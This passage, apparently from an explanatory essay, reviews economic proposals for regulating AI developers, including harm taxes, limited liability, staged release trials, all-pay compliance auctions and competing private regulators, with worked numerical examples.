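*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines what happens when developers and society disagree about how much harm a system will do. The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the harm that occurs. This tax leads developers to make the right decisions if they hold the same beliefs as society. But suppose releasing a system would earn its developer 6, the regulator expects it to do harm worth 10, and the developer sincerely expects harm worth 2. The developer expects a tax bill of 2, so it releases the system.

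Limited liability causes a similar failure even when everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose the expected harm of 10 comes from a 1% chance of damage worth 1,000, and the developer can pay no more than its revenue of 6. Its expected bill is then 0.06.

The regulator could charge for the harm in advance, using its own estimate. That largely corrects the decision to release, but not the size of a trial before release. In the model, a trial on n users reveals the risk with probability (n/k)^a, where k is the number of users that makes discovery certain and a is between 0 and 1. If N is the population and Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the immediate cost per user, the best trial size, up to k, is

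n = k(aΛN/k)^(1/(1 − a)).

An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it puts a higher value on Λ. If a = 0.5, a developer whose Λ is twice society's wants a trial four times as large. The regulator could correct for this by adjusting the tax, but only if it knew what the developer believed. Developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less tax. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show that limited liability also leads to oversized trials when the regulator charges in advance.

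Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a trial of the socially optimal size, then uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because an optimistic developer will release as widely as the limit allows. The trial produces information that neither side had, but unlike the audit menu, it doesn't make developers sort themselves by revealing what they already know. A regulator could therefore use both.

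More than 50 financial regulators already run limited trials of this kind, known as sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example from AI. The comparison is loose because Anthropic presented the release mainly as a way to help defenders fix their software, and chose the participants itself.

A small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophe. When a developer can't reverse a release, as with published weights, the regulator should, under the theory, skip the trial and use the available evidence to decide whether to allow the release.

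The recommendation has also changed over time. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) favoured mandatory testing combined with liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023, revised 2024) let the developer choose how innovative a system to build, and found that testing and approval couldn't guarantee the right choice. The 2026 model starts with a system that already exists, so its policy is ideal only for deciding whether and how widely to release it. Guerreiro and colleagues add that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risks, and courts can collect damages. The running example meets the first two conditions, so the developer's ability to pay is especially important there.

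### Letting developers compete

A pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction, a contest in which losers don't get back what they spent. Each developer spends money on making its model comply and submits the model to the regulator. The regulator rejects models below a compliance threshold and pairs the rest at random. Every accepted developer may release its model, and the developer with the more compliant model in each pair also wins a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review.

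Let p be the cost of just meeting the threshold, v the value that a developer puts on the premium, and F(v) the share of developers that value it less. The developer's best spending is

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)dz.

If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a developer that values the premium at v spends v² more than the minimum, so one that values it at 0.4 spends 0.16 more. In simulations by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a threshold alone. The simulations drew developers' valuations from assumed distributions, so they illustrate the theory but don't test how companies would behave.

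The auction reveals how much a developer values release and the premium, but not how hazardous its system is, because the model assumes that the same spending buys every developer the same level of compliance. The auction also needs a single scale of compliance and enough rivals to make collusion difficult. It seems better suited to improving safeguards across many ordinary products than to identifying the few most dangerous systems.

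In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making private regulators compete. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards leave decisions about public values to people whom voters can't remove. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to invent better ways of monitoring AI. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

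Developers would also have a reason to buy from the most lenient regulator. Suppose two licensed regulators offer the audit menu above, and one detects 90% of high types while the other detects 45%. Entering is worth −2.0 to a high type at the first and 0.25 at the second, so high types would go to the second. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government check each private regulator's results against the required outcomes. These checks could work for fraudulent bank transactions, which are frequent enough to count, but a regulator that overlooks a catastrophic hazard may have a perfect record until the catastrophe happens.

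### What a regulator must know, promise and resist

A menu works only if the regulator knows roughly what its options are worth to developers, and a regulator with a weak test needs much more accurate estimates. With a good test, a fee of 0.5 and a penalty of 2, low types enter the audit whenever strict rules would cost them more than about 0.63, and high types enter only if the rules would cost them more than 23. If the test detects only half of high types, they start to enter once the rules cost them more than 3, which is the cost assumed in the example.

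The regulator also has to keep promises that it will be tempted to break. Once the types have sorted themselves, only low types enter the audit, so every failure is a false alarm and the regulator would like to excuse it. But if developers expect light rules even after a failure, high types will enter too. The regulator may also be tempted to tighten the rules for developers that have revealed themselves as high types by skipping the audit. If those developers expect this to leave them worse off by more than another 2, they will enter the audit instead. Putting the terms in a statute would make both promises more credible but mistakes slower to fix.

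Lobbying is a further risk, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape AI rules in their own interest. A large developer might welcome a $200 million penalty that a small rival with a harmless system couldn't afford to risk. In the audit menu, however, weakening the test would do more harm than removing the fee and the penalty. If lobbyists removed both charges, every developer would enter, and the regulator's expected loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.36, the same as with a compulsory audit. If they kept both but weakened the test so that 60% of high types passed, high types would again enter, and the loss would be 1.36.
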